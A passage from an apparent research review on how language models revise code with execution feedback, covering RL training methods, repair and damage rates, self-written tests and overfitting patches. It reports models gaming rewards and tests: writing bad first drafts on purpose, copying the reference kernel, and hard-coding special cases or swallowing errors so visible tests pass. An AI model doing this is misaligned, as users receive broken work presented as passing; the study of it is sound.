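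On CodeContests, training raised the 8B model's score with the feedback loop by 5.5 points but lowered its score with independent drafts by 2.1, so better drafts can't explain the improvement. The 70B model improved at both, by 12.7 points with the loop and 4.1 with independent drafts, which suggests that about a third of its gain with the loop came from writing better programs in general.

The skill carried over unevenly to other problems. On HumanEval+, the 70B model's feedback loop beat independent drafts by 1.8 points both before and after training, so better drafts could account for all of its 5.4-point gain there. The 8B model's loop scored 1.4 points below independent drafts before training and 2.0 points above them afterwards. On MBPP+, the 8B model's advantage from looping rose from 2.2 to 6.1 points.

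### What random feedback did to the trained models

When given feedback from unrelated problems, the trained models repaired far fewer programs. Their pass@1 fell, and the gap grew with the number of attempts. Their pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten loops succeeds, fell only slightly. Gehring and colleagues conclude that a trained model given useless feedback still writes a series of varied programs, one of which may be right, but repairs any given program less reliably.

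Training therefore seems to have taught the models both to vary their programs and to use feedback. The untrained models often returned the same program even after a message pointed out the error, while the trained ones made larger changes.

The random-feedback test covered the trained models, so it can't show by itself how much of the skill came from training. In an ablation, Gehring and colleagues trained another 8B model whose prompt after each attempt only asked it to try again. It solved 10.9 per cent of the CodeContests test problems, compared with 10.5 per cent for the untrained model and 16.0 per cent for the model trained with feedback. The model trained without feedback also had to write three programs every time, even if an earlier one passed the visible tests, so the missing feedback may not account for the whole difference.

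The trained models could also use more attempts than they had practised with. For a fixed total number of programs, loops of five attempts worked best, and ten gave no further benefit. But training helped less when the models could write more programs in total. When the 70B model could write 100 programs and submit ten, training raised its score from 50.3 to 54.5 per cent. Each training run took about 20 hours, on 288 graphics processors for the 8B model and 2,304 for the 70B model, so training makes sense mainly for a model that will answer many requests.

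### Why finished programs need not teach repair

SFT on finished programs trains a model to write a good program y* when it sees a request x. It raises

$$\log \pi(y^* \mid x),$$

where π is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. A revision depends on a different quantity,

$$\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1, f_1),$$

where y₁ is the model's own failed draft, f₁ is the feedback on it and y₂ is the revision. The first expression contains neither a failed draft nor feedback, so a model can improve greatly at the first task and get no better at the second.

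In *The Art of Repair*, Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) found that a fine-tuned model can do worse with feedback than without it. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of buggy and fixed Java code, then tested them on 217 real bugs from the Defects4J collection. When DeepSeek-Coder wrote ten patches at once, it fixed 24 bugs before fine-tuning and 97 after training on just 1,000 pairs. The fine-tuned model fixed only 63 when it spread its ten patches over five rounds with feedback. Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning improved with feedback, from 28 bugs with ten patches at once to 74 over five rounds.

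Part of that contrast may come from the study's use of beam search to generate ten patches at once. Beam search keeps the most probable versions of a text, which tend to be near-copies of each other. The models without fine-tuning fixed almost no bugs with their later patches, so feedback may have helped them partly by making the patches differ. Fine-tuning was still worthwhile overall, since the fine-tuned Llama fixed 96 bugs without feedback.

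Adding failed drafts to the SFT examples solves only part of the problem. Gehring and colleagues collected 313,639 successful conversations from the 70B Llama model and trained the 8B and 70B models on the final replies. Test scores fell slightly, from 10.5 to 10.0 per cent for the 8B model and from 27.5 to 27.2 per cent for the 70B model. The 70B model had written the drafts itself, so unfamiliar mistakes are unlikely to explain its result. A more likely reason is that SFT only imitates successes. RL also makes failed revisions less likely, and it keeps drawing new drafts from the model as it changes, so the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes.

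Failed programs can be useful in supervised fine-tuning. In another experiment, Gehring and colleagues collected 1.48 million failed programs that an 8B model wrote during reinforcement learning and paired each with a correct solution. A separate repair model trained on these pairs raised the first model's score from 10.9 to 12.6 per cent.

### Learning when to leave a program alone

Before RLEF, researchers had trained other models to revise code. CYCLE taught models with 350 million to 3 billion parameters to refine their programs, and LeDex used SFT and RL to teach two CodeLlama models to debug. SCoRe, which appeared at about the same time as RLEF, used RL to train a model to give two successive answers without execution feedback.

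SCoRe begins by rewarding the second answer while keeping the first close to what the model would originally have written. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, and training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the model repeating its first answer. Of its wrong second programs, 93 per cent were almost identical to the first, compared with 32 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Limiting changes to the first program therefore limited changes to the second as well. Training no longer collapsed when they first used SFT to make the model write a different second program.

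Their own method, CoCoS, uses RL to train the model on both programs and drops that constraint. The next table compares its results on MBPP with those of other ways of training the same model. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the shares of problems that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| Training | First draft correct | After one revision | Repair rate α | Damage rate β |
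|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on examples with one or two programs | 44.2% | 44.4% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| SFT of a separate correction model | 43.8% | 48.8% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| ReVISE, an SFT method that also learns when to stop | 34.6% | 41.2% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| RL on the second program only | 46.4% | 48.6% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| RL on both programs (CoCoS) | 45.0% | 54.2% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The separate correction model repaired wrong programs as often as CoCoS did, but it broke correct ones more than three times as often. Training on pairs in which the first program is always wrong can cause this, because the model learns to always change something. None of these models received an error message at test time, so the table measures how well they revised their own code without feedback. The gains were smaller on problems unlike the training set, such as HumanEval, where revision added 3 points for the same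 CoCoS model.

### Giving credit to a failed draft

In a feedback loop, a wrong draft can be useful if its error message leads to a correct program. Reinforcement learning that scores each program separately gives the draft no credit for this. But *MusaCoder* (2026), a system for writing graphics-processor code, warns that scoring only the final program doesn't reward the model for writing a good first draft. Users wait longer when the first draft is weak, even if the loop eventually repairs it.

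Cho and colleagues saw an extreme version. When they rewarded only the improvement from the first program to the second, the model learned to write bad first drafts on purpose. Their final reward, with r₁ and r₂ as the shares of tests the two programs pass, is

$$R = (r_2 - r_1) + 0.5\,r_1 = r_2 - 0.5\,r_1.$$

This formula still gives 1 for a wrong program followed by a right one and only 0.5 for two right ones. In practice, the quality of first programs did not collapse, perhaps because a model that tends to repeat itself needs a good first program to write a good second one. A stronger model might well learn to write a wrong program first to get the higher score.

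*MURPHY* (2025) passes credit backwards through a tree of attempts. Suppose a draft passes 40 per cent of its tests, and two revisions pass 60 and 100 per cent. One version of the method gives the draft the best of the three scores, 1.0. The other averages the draft's score with the mean score of its revisions, which gives (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6 if later scores are not discounted. Averaging rewards a good first draft more strongly, because the draft's own score still counts. With models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, MURPHY scored up to 6 points higher than earlier methods for training on execution feedback.

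*MusaCoder* instead keeps the main reward on the first program and uses later repairs as extra information about how good that program was.

Partial credit also helps when few programs pass every test. Cho and colleagues' model reached 54.2 per cent on MBPP when rewarded for the share of tests passed, and 51.2 per cent when rewarded only for passing all of them. Its first drafts were equally good in both cases. *Beyond Binary* (2026) applies partial credit to both single attempts and loops. But the credit has to reflect progress towards a correct program. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding code that merely compiled, and their model learned to write code that compiled but gave wrong results.

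### Faster GPU code

Kevin is a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Speed matters as well as correctness, so a kernel that passes its tests may still have room for improvement. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and an incorrect one scores 0.

During training, the model makes four attempts at each task. The reward for each attempt is its own score, plus 0.4 times the next score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. A failed kernel followed by kernels scoring 1.0 and 1.5 gets a reward of 0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64.

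Baronio and colleagues compared Kevin with the untrained model and with a version trained by RL on single attempts. Each model generated 128 kernels per task for 100 new tasks. The table gives the share of tasks with a correct kernel and the average speed of the fastest one, where 1.0 matches PyTorch.

| Model | 128 drafts, correct | 128 drafts, speed | 16 loops of 8, correct | 16 loops of 8, speed |
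|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54% | 0.42 | 57% | 0.53 |
| RL on single attempts | 73% | 0.70 | 82% | 0.85 |
| RL on several attempts (Kevin) | 76% | 0.65 | 82% | 1.10 |

RL on single attempts was enough for a model to reach 82 per cent correct with a loop. Training on several attempts, as Kevin was, mainly improved the speed of the code. Looping raised the average speed of Kevin's code by 0.45, compared with 0.15 for the model trained on single attempts, although Kevin's independent drafts were slightly slower than that model's.

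The difference in averages probably comes from a limited number of tasks. Both trained models beat PyTorch on 43 per cent of tasks, but Kevin was at least 1.5 times as fast on 20 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the other model. The experiment also doesn't show whether Kevin learned to read error messages and timings or to keep building on its earlier kernels. Random feedback would help distinguish the two.

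An earlier attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model failed because the model rarely wrote a correct kernel. Copying the PyTorch reference was often the only way it earned a reward, so RL reinforced the copying. RL can improve a model at a task only if the model sometimes solves it without cheating. Later work on GPU code includes *MusaCoder* and *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026).

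### Reasoning models

Training a model to reason at length before it answers may also improve its revisions, even if the training doesn't target revision. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* tested four models on 32 hard problems from the programming practice site LeetCode, in both Python and Java, with up to ten rounds each. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving after the other two, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, had levelled off.

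Both DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference between them. The reasoning models' advantage was clearest with wrong answers. The table combines both languages and shows how often the next program passed more tests.

| Models | After a wrong answer | After exceeding the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 163 of 292 (56%) | 25 of 111 (23%) |
| Non-reasoning | 244 of 892 (27%) | 21 of 119 (18%) |

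The reasoning models did little better at fixing slow programs, which usually need a different algorithm. Counting any increase in tests passed as progress is also a lenient standard. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 passed 99.56 per cent of the tests in nine of its ten attempts and 99.85 per cent in the other, which counts as an improvement even though all ten programs were too slow.

The study's choice of problems exaggerates some of the gains. Its 32 problems were the ones the models had failed most often in a first test on 450. In that test DeepSeek-R1 solved 84 per cent of the Python problems, compared with 72 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, yet it solved none of the 32 and V3 solved three. R1 probably failed some of them by chance and would have solved a few on a second try without feedback. It went on to solve 69 per cent of the 32 within ten rounds, which is too large a rise to be luck alone.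 But without a comparison with new attempts made without feedback, it isn't clear whether reasoning models understand feedback better or solve more problems on each attempt.

### Can small models correct themselves?

Older studies found that weak models gained little from revision and sometimes did worse. Arimbur argues that this has changed, because even Llama 3.1 8B improved on both sets of problems without special training. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the model gains from revision compared with stopping after one draft but could do as well or better by starting again. Before training, the same model did worse with Gehring and colleagues' loop than with independent drafts on CodeContests and HumanEval+, and Arimbur's own comparison on HumanEval also favored independent drafts.

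Model size matters, but it is at best a rough guide to how well a model repairs its own code. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, Llama 3.3 70B repaired 61 per cent of its 28 failed drafts, while the 8B model repaired 30 per cent of its 54. The 70B model also had a harder set to repair, since it had failed on fewer problems. But Qwen3 32B repaired only 40 per cent of its 20 failures.

The quality of a model's drafts seems to matter more than its size. Verma measured a similar penalty for seeing a failed program in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters (6.9 points) and a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion (4.5 points). Both models solved about 60 per cent of problems on the first draft.

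Newer models can do much better than older ones of the same size. With the same three-attempt loop and no extra training, Llama 3.0 8B solved 3.2 per cent of the CodeContests test problems and Llama 3.1 8B solved 10.5 per cent. Gehring and colleagues did not report results for independent drafts from the older model, so the improvement may come more from better programming than from better use of feedback.

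Training on feedback had a larger effect on revision than model size did. On CodeContests, revising with feedback beat independent drafts by 6.3 points for the 8B model after RL, but by only 1.2 points for the 70B model without RL. The larger model still solved 27.4 per cent of problems, against 16.0 per cent for the smaller one, because its drafts were much better. ManimCode's 4-billion-parameter model also benefited from RL on its own failed programs.

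Whether a model can use feedback also depends on the task. Small untrained models repaired hardly any of their failed animation programs, but McAndrews's 3-billion-parameter Llama clearly gained from feedback on HumanEval. HumanEval problems require short functions in ordinary Python, which even a small model has seen many times. An error message about an unfamiliar library helps only if the model knows, or can look up, what it should have written.

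## Revising code without a reliable test

Most of the loops described so far relied on tests that someone else had written. Much real code has no tests, and a developer may just ask a model to check a program for bugs. The model must then judge whether the program is wrong and whether its revision is better, with no test to catch its mistakes. Models can write their own tests, but an incorrect test can lead them to revise correct programs.

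### Looking for bugs with no test at all

Wang-Lin and colleagues measured what happens when a model keeps looking for bugs in the same program. They took 20 programming-contest problems with 40 C++ submissions each, some correct and some not, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B revise every submission repeatedly. The prompt contained the current program and a note that it might or might not contain bugs, but no problem statement, test results or record of earlier revisions. They used hidden tests to check whether each version was correct.

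The model used one of two formats, either rewriting the whole file or naming the most important bug and replacing a single block of code. The table gives the repair and damage rates with greedy decoding and the limit α/(α + β) that the two-rate model from the first section predicts.

| Model | Edit | Submissions at the start | α | β | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Single block | Correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 0.17 |
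| | Single block | Incorrect | 0.023 | 0.261 | 0.08 |
| | Whole file | Correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 0.20 |
| | Whole file | Incorrect | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single block | Correct | 0.041 | 0.424 | 0.09 |
| | Single block | Incorrect | 0.004 | 0.440 | 0.01 |
| | Whole file | Correct | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.14 |
| | Whole file | Incorrect | 0.019 | 0.063 | 0.23 |

The damage rate is higher than the repair rate in seven of the eight rows. Single-block edits did the most harm, perhaps because the model could change one part of a calculation without adjusting the rest. Wang-Lin and colleagues also suspect that a model prefers one way of writing a given program and mistakes other correct versions for faulty ones.

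The limits are only rough. In the two-rate model, the limit doesn't depend on the starting programs, yet for Gemini's whole-file edits it is 20 per cent in runs that start from correct submissions and 58 per cent in runs that start from incorrect ones. The limits differ because the two sets of runs measure different things. A run that starts from a correct submission can count towards α only after the model has broken the program, so α shows how often the model repairs its own errors. In runs that start from incorrect submissions, β shows how often the model breaks a program it has already repaired. The model may be less likely to judge its own repairs faulty than someone else's code, which would explain why β is lower in these runs.

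The greedy runs also ended as soon as a version repeated, so a program the model had stopped changing counted as only one safe round, although it would have stayed safe indefinitely. When Wang-Lin and colleagues made word choice partly random and allowed 100 rounds, the damage rate for Gemini's whole-file edits to correct submissions fell from 0.165 to 0.015, and the repair rate fell from 0.040 to 0.003.

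Leaving out the problem statement makes this test harder than ordinary code review, because nobody could tell from `count_long` alone whether the user wanted `>` or `>=`. But models also report bugs that don't exist when they know what the program should do. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. They gave the models a description of each task but no test results, and asked whether a program met the description. The models often rejected correct programs, and they made more mistakes when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Arimbur's step-by-step prompt, which asked for the cause of the error, seemed to help, but it was used only on programs that had failed a test. If the program may be correct, asking for a fix suggests a fault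 that might not exist.

### Edits that undo each other

With greedy decoding and no history in the prompt, the same program should always get the same revision. Once an earlier version returns, the loop repeats forever. In one of Wang-Lin and colleagues' examples, Gemini went back and forth over the length of a domain name:

```cpp
q *= l - k + 1;   // original program, and again after round 2
q *= l - k;       // after round 1
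```

In round 1, the model wrote that the length should be `l - k + 1`, which the program already had, but then replaced it with `l - k`. In round 2, it changed the line back. Some cycles alternate between a correct and an incorrect version, so the result depends on when the loop stops. Single-block edits led to more and longer cycles than whole-file edits.

A system can detect a cycle by remembering earlier versions:

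```python
def revise_until_repeat(program):
    seen = set()
    while program not in seen:
        seen.add(program)
        program = revise(program)
    return program
```

This saves rounds, but it can't show which version in the cycle is correct. It returns whichever one the loop reached first.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads, that controls how readily it edits. To find it, they averaged the activations for programs in which the model was at least 90 per cent sure of a bug, then subtracted the average for programs it was equally sure were clean. When they subtracted half of this difference from the activations during revision, the model stopped editing, so every correct program stayed correct and no incorrect one was repaired. Adding half of it produced slightly more rounds of editing, but the model also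 began to quote lines that weren't in the program, and the system couldn't apply those edits. In a separate demonstration, adding the difference made the model report a bug in a correct program that printed "Hello, World!", while subtracting it made the model accept the misspelled "Hello, Word!".

The direction reflects whether the model believes the code has a bug, and that belief may be only weakly related to whether it does. In the two-rate model, multiplying α and β by the same factor changes how fast the loop approaches its limit but not the limit itself. A more cautious model breaks fewer correct programs but also repairs fewer incorrect ones. Raising the limit requires evidence that distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones.

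### Bug reports for bugs already fixed

Coding agents can gather such evidence by running the program, but they don't always act on it. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 real bug reports from Python projects, all for bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, although agents could change tests, comments and documentation. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, made needless changes in 35 to 65 per cent of cases.

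The instructions made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5 | 88.5 |

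Models often changed the code even when they recognised that the bug was gone. Sonnet recognised this in about 80 per cent of cases with either instruction to reproduce the bug, but it left the code unchanged more often when the prompt said that making no change was acceptable. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason had no significant effect.

The study counted edits rather than broken programs, and a needless edit may be harmless, so these figures don't measure how often revision breaks code. They do show that models far stronger than the two Wang-Lin and colleagues tested still tend to make needless edits.

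Permission to make no change can lead agents to leave partly fixed bugs alone. In 150 cases where a weaker model had left an inadequate fix, the instruction giving this permission raised the share in which the agent wrongly made no change from 71 to 81 per cent for Sonnet and from 77 to 94 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. The agents rarely finished these repairs under either instruction, so the share of bugs solved fell by less than 3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The permission did no measurable harm on bugs that nobody had tried to fix. It seems a good default for an agent that handles many old or duplicate reports.

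### Tests the model writes for itself

A model can also write tests based on its understanding of the task and run the program against them. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studied this with four models. Each model wrote a program and ten tests from the task description, ran the tests, and revised the program if any failed.

One task asked for the largest index at which a list element is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o wrote a correct function, equivalent to this one, and then a wrong test:

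```python
def can_arrange(arr):
    drops = [i for i in range(1, len(arr)) if arr[i] < arr[i-1]]
    return max(drops, default=-1)

assert can_arrange([5, 4, 3, 2, 1]) == 1   # should be 4
```

The function correctly returned 4, but the test failed because its expected value was wrong. The failure message accurately showed what the program had returned, but it also included the wrong expected value. GPT-4o then reinterpreted the task to agree with the test and broke its program.

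When GPT-4o wrote ten tests for each HumanEval problem, 90 per cent of the expected outputs were right, but only 59 per cent of the sets had no errors. If the errors were independent, about 35 per cent of the sets (0.9¹⁰) would be error-free, so the errors evidently cluster in certain problems, probably those the model misinterprets or whose answers are hard to work out by hand. Larger sets are more likely to contain an error, and with 20 tests per problem, the error-free share fell to 48 per cent.

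Chen, Tao and colleagues also ran the loop with correct tests. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval+ problems solved after two rounds in which the model received the details of failed tests.

| Model | First draft | Correct tests | Its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 |

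All four models' scores rose when they revised their code using correct tests and fell when they used tests they had written themselves. Most of the failures that triggered a revision came from correct programs. Of GPT-4o's first drafts, 33.5 per cent were correct but failed its tests, while 9.8 per cent were incorrect and failed. Its score dropped by 3.7 points after one round of revision. Since the loop revises only programs that fail, GPT-4o must have broken at least 11 per cent of the correct programs that failed its tests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives at least 21 per cent.

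### How many wrong tests are too many

Suppose each of ten tests has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and any wrong test rejects a correct program. A correct program then fails with probability w = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. Suppose also that the tests catch a share c = 0.9 of incorrect programs, that the model repairs a share r = 0.3 of those, and that it breaks a share d = 0.25 of the correct programs it revises. The effective repair rate is then cr = 0.27 and the effective damage rate is wd = 0.10. With 100 programs, the outcome depends on how many are correct at the start:

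| Correct at first | False alarms | Repaired | Broken | Correct after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 77.4 |
| 30 | 12 | 18.9 | 3.0 | 45.9 |

With the same model and tests, revision reduces the number of correct programs on the easy set and increases it on the hard set. At these rates, revision leaves that number unchanged when 73 per cent of the first drafts are correct.

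GPT-4o's results on LiveCodeBench follow this pattern. The last two rows give the percentage correct after one round.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts correct | 89.3 | 33.1 | 6.0 |
| False alarms, as a share of all failures | 87 | 30 | 6 |
| After pass-or-fail feedback | 89.9 | 41.1 | 6.0 |
| After details of failed tests | 85.5 | 36.0 | 8.6 |

Better tests can't explain the gains on harder problems, because the tests got worse. They rejected 63 per cent of GPT-4o's correct programs on easy problems, 85 per cent on medium ones and all of the few on hard ones. Revision helped because there were so few correct programs to break. (At one point the paper states that false alarms outnumber true ones on medium and hard problems, but its own measurements show the reverse.)

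On easy and medium problems, GPT-4o did better when it was told only that a test had failed than when it also saw the details of the failure. Those details include the wrong expected output, which gives the model something specific to imitate.

### Reading values instead of verdicts

One remedy is to keep the test's input and discard its expected output. On HumanEval, 98 per cent of GPT-4o's test inputs were valid. Chen, Tao and colleagues ran the program on each input and gave the model an execution trace like LDB's, but without a pass-or-fail result or an expected answer. The model then judged whether the program did what the task required. In the `can_arrange` example, GPT-4o traced the values through the function, concluded that 4 was correct and did not change the program.

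After two rounds on HumanEval+, this method scored 88.4 per cent with GPT-4o and 87.2 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 85.4 and 79.3 per cent for the loop that showed failed tests. The method avoided most of the losses but improved little on the first drafts. Averaged over three sets of problems, the four models' scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.6 points. Part of the advantage may also come from the instructions, because with a trace the model had to judge whether each block was correct, whereas with a failed test it was told to repair the program.

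Newer agents seem to work in a similar way without instruction. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined agents working on 500 real bug reports. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files and solved the problem, the files contained an average of 20 statements that printed a value and 5 assertions that checked one. Printing a value can't wrongly report that correct code has failed, though the agent can still misread the value.

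In their experiments, self-written tests had little effect on the number of problems solved. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files. When prompted to write them, it solved 359 of the 500 problems, the same number as before, with 27 newly solved and 27 newly lost. Two other models, told not to write new tests, solved 9 and 13 fewer problems, neither a significant difference, and used 33 and 49 per cent fewer input tokens. Each setting was run only once, so some of the 27 gains and 27 losses are probably random variation. The agents could also run the projects' existing tests throughout, so the study doesn't show how useful self-written tests are when there are no others.

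Writing a correct test for a whole project is harder than writing one for a short function. *REAgent* (2026) reports that only 13 per cent of tests generated without its method were correct, compared with 23 to 46 per cent with it. Not all the incorrect tests would cause false alarms, because a test also counted as incorrect if it failed to reproduce the original bug. *REAgent* found that even these imperfect tests helped agents solve problems, which is plausible when most first attempts are wrong.

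### Good tests, old results

Even when the tests are right, a model can break a correct program if it keeps revising after they pass. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Qwen2.5-7B had to revise 30 faulty functions three times each, whether or not an earlier revision had succeeded. With up-to-date test results in the prompt, 82 per cent of the programs were correct after one round, 67 per cent after two and 69 per cent after three. The model had produced a correct program at some point in 85 per cent of runs, but in 16 per cent of all runs it had broken that program by the end.

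A model can also undo a correct repair when it is shown test results from an earlier draft. One task required a cipher that shifts letters by 4 places, but the first draft shifted them by 12. After the shift was corrected to 4, the experimenters showed the 7B model the failure report from the old draft, and the model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs.

The experiment tested this on correct programs for 27 tasks, with five runs per task, and the model could return a program unchanged. The table shows how many of the 135 programs the model broke.

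| Feedback in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Current test results | 5 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
| Results from an older, faulty version | 12 | 34 |

For the 14B model, the difference between old and current results is statistically significant. Neutral text did half as much damage as old results, so the mere presence of a report seems to encourage editing. Reitich found a similar effect on MBPP, where adding another model's material to the revision prompt raised the number of correct programs broken from 28 to 100 out of 357.

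After several edits, an agent's prompt can easily contain test output from an earlier version of the program. A system can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the program with each result and discarding results whose fingerprint doesn't match the current version.

Outdated instructions can do similar damage in current tools. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects whose `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for coding agents, no longer matched the code. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence that led the agents to follow the existing code prevented all such rewrites. Claude Code made none with or without the sentence.

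### Keeping the earlier version

Another safeguard is to keep the last version that passed a check and accept a revision only if it passes too. *Looping Is Not Reliability* tried this with Qwen2.5-7B and a reliable set of extra tests. With the safeguard, all 135 correct programs were still correct at the end, compared with 122 without it. But the model repaired fewer incorrect programs, 93 of 135 instead of 100, perhaps because it could no longer build on an imperfect revision.

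At those rates, the safeguard has a net benefit when more than 35 per cent of programs are correct at the start. The estimate is uncertain because all 13 losses came from three tasks.

Without tests to determine which programs to keep, the system has to rely on a model's assessment. When Qwen2.5-7B's own assessment was the only check, it accepted a program in nearly every run, and 29.5 per cent of the accepted programs were wrong. Also requiring programs to pass the visible tests cut the share of wrong programs among those accepted to 2.4 per cent.

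### Agreement between programs and tests

When no single test can be trusted, a system can compare many programs and tests. CodeT (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) generates many of both and favours the programs whose outputs match each other and the tests. If eight of ten independent programs return 4 for the list in `can_arrange`, a lone test with an expected output of 1 is probably wrong.

Agreement helps less when the judges share misunderstandings. Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of incorrect programs. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same incorrect program 4 per cent of the time. In general, the probability is

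$$f_1f_2 + D,$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the two error rates and D measures how far the mistakes coincide. *Looping Is Not Reliability* measured D at 0.06 for the 7B and 14B Qwen models, which would raise the 4 per cent to 10. A DeepSeek model made more independent mistakes, but at the same acceptance rate 24 per cent of the programs it accepted were wrong, compared with 4 to 5 per cent for the Qwen models. A different model family is a useful second judge only if it is also accurate.

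Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs the original program and the suggested fix on the same tests before accepting the reviewer's complaint. Without trusted tests, a system could instead search for an input for which the two versions give different outputs and ask the user which is right, though none of these studies tried this. For `count_long`, the question would be whether "milk" counts as a word with more than four letters. A user can answer that without reading any code, and the answer becomes a reliable test.

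## Code that passes its tests and gets worse

Even correct tests cover only some of the inputs a program will meet. A revision loop accepts any program that passes the visible tests, so it can accept one that works on those inputs and fails on many others. In this version of `count_long`, the model has kept the faulty `>=` and added a special case:

```python
def count_long(words, n):
    if n == 4:
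        n = 5
    return sum(len(w) >= n for w in words)

assert count_long(["tea", "milk", "water"], 4) == 1
assert count_long(["coffee"], 2) == 1
assert count_long([], 4) == 0
```

All three visible tests pass. The right fix was to change `>=` to `>`, but this revision only adjusts the one value of `n` that caused a failure. In a hidden test with "tea", "milk" and `n` set to 3, the function returns 2 instead of 1.

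A revision can also hide an error instead of fixing it. Suppose `average_score` crashes on an empty list, where the user wanted 0. If the model wraps the calculation in `try` and adds `except Exception: return 0`, the test for the empty list passes. But the function now returns 0 for a list that contains text, and the user sees a plausible score instead of an error. The model can also make the tests pass by deleting the feature that causes a crash, if no test checks that feature.

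This problem is older than language models. A repair that passes every available test but is still wrong is called an "overfitting patch", a term that *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces to early research on automatic program repair. The paper also cites an analysis of SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, in which such patches inflated the published scores by 6.2 percentage points on average.

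### Visible and hidden results over rounds

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how a loop with execution feedback affects this gap. For each of 449 bug reports, a model wrote a repair and a test. If the repair failed the test, the loop revised either the repair or the test, for up to 15 rounds. The tests written by the projects' developers stayed hidden.

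With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first repairs passed the generated test, but 50 of those (22 per cent) failed the hidden tests. The loop got 22 of the other 220 repairs to pass the generated test, and 14 of those 22 (64 per cent) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the loop also got 22 repairs to pass, and 13 of them failed the hidden tests.

The loop still corrected more repairs than it broke, with a net gain of five for Claude. At least 12 of the 14 wrong repairs had already been wrong before the loop, but now they passed the visible test, so a user would have received them as finished work.

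One of the wrong repairs suppressed an error. According to the bug report, Django, a web framework, should have displayed stored data as JSON, a common text format. The revised code converted each value to JSON and, if that failed, displayed the placeholder for an empty field. The generated test contained only a value that converts successfully, while the hidden test also included one that doesn't.

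Programs accepted in late rounds are more likely to be wrong. Suppose each round makes a failing program correct with probability α, and with probability γ turns it into one that passes the visible tests but is still wrong. The share of newly accepted programs that are wrong is then

$$\frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\gamma}.$$

With α = 0.20 and γ = 0.03, the share is 13 per cent. If α falls to 0.04 because the easy faults are gone, while γ stays the same, the share rises to 43 per cent. These values of α and γ are invented, but Ahmed and colleagues started their loop on repairs that had already failed, where the formula predicts a high share. Some of their 64 per cent also comes from faulty generated tests, which the previous section covers.

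Better tests reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. When the loop had access to the developers' tests for the bug, 5.8 per cent of Claude's passing repairs and 11.3 per cent of GPT-4o's broke something else in the project.

Security tests can also miss faults. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6 and 18.8 per cent of programs that passed all visible functional and security tests failed hidden ones. With one Qwen model, the share was 9.8 per cent in the baseline and 15.6 per cent with feedback. A DeepSeek model made no revisions in 55 cases, because every draft passed the visible tests, but five of those drafts failed the hidden ones.

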